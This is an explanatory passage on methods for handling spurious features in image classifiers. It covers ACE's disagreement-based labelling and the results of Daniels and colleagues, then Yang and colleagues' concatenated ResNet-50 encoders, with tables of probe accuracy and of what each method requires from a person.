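In terms of the two-weight model, ACE tries to learn both (1, 0) and (0, 1). It uses unlabelled images to find where the two solutions differ, and a person then labels a conflicting example to decide between them. This takes few labels because exactly one of the two classifiers is right on each disputed image. Even if the intended classifier is right on only 80% of the disputed images, it would be right on most of five randomly chosen ones about 94% of the time.

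ACE relies on an assumed minimum for how often the two features disagree in the unlabelled images. If that minimum is 10% and there are 1,000 images, the default version picks 50 images for the first classifier to label positive and the second negative, and 50 for the reverse. Setting the minimum too high forces the classifiers to disagree on images where the real features agree.

Daniels and colleagues tested this on six image and text datasets, including versions of Waterbirds and CelebA with a perfect spurious correlation. Assuming that the features disagree on at least 10% of images gave the best results of any method when the true rate was 10%, but accuracy fell as the true rate rose. Assuming at least 50% gave the best results when the true rate was 50% or more, and poor results when it was lower. They also propose a way to estimate the rate without labels.

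Those tests involved two clearly defined features. F candidates can disagree on a yes-or-no question in 2^F − 2 ways, so two candidates can disagree in 2 ways and ten can disagree in 1,022. A photograph may contain more than ten features that could explain the label, and the method can't select the intended one if none of its candidates has learned it.

Combining several encoders keeps more features without trying to identify them. Yang and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks separately on ImageNet with different random seeds, concatenated their representations and fitted a linear probe to the result. They split a fixed amount of training equally among the networks, so with four networks, each got a quarter. The table shows the probes' percentage accuracy on ImageNet, iNaturalist 2018 (photographs of species) and CIFAR-100.

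| Encoders joined | Training steps for each | ImageNet | iNaturalist | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 450,000 | 78.4 | 33.7 | 71.0 |
| 2 | 200,000 | 78.5 | 40.4 | 74.2 |
| 4 | 100,000 | 78.3 | 42.9 | 76.8 |
| 5 | 80,000 | 77.8 | 46.2 | 77.1 |

The paper's headline gain of 9% is in percentage points, from 33.7% to 42.9% on iNaturalist. Four fully trained encoders showed a similar gain, reaching 46.6% compared with 37.3% for a single network of the same total size, so the number of weights can't explain the improvement.

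Joining the encoders made almost no difference on ImageNet. This suggests that the networks had learned different features that were equally useful for ImageNet but not equally useful for identifying species, as one would expect if ImageNet training is underspecified. It also counts against the idea that training on the same data leads every network to the same representation. However, part of the gain in the table may simply come from the probe having 8,192 inputs with four encoders instead of 2,048 with one. The pretraining takes no more compute, but using the classifier means running four networks on every image.

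A model with more features is more likely to have the intended one, but it may also have more spurious ones. These tests didn't measure which features the probe used.

The methods differ in what a person has to know or provide beyond ordinary labels for the task:

| Method | What a person has to provide |
|---|---|
| Group DRO | a list of the spurious features, and a label for each in every training image |
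| IRM | data from environments where the spurious links differ in enough independent ways |
| Generated backgrounds | the knowledge that backgrounds are irrelevant, descriptions of new scenes, and group labels |
| Right for the Right Regions | words for the objects and for common backgrounds |
| PrimeNet | a rule for finding the important part of the input |
| ACE | unlabelled images on which the features disagree, a minimum rate of disagreement, and a few labels |
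| Joined encoders | nothing about the features |
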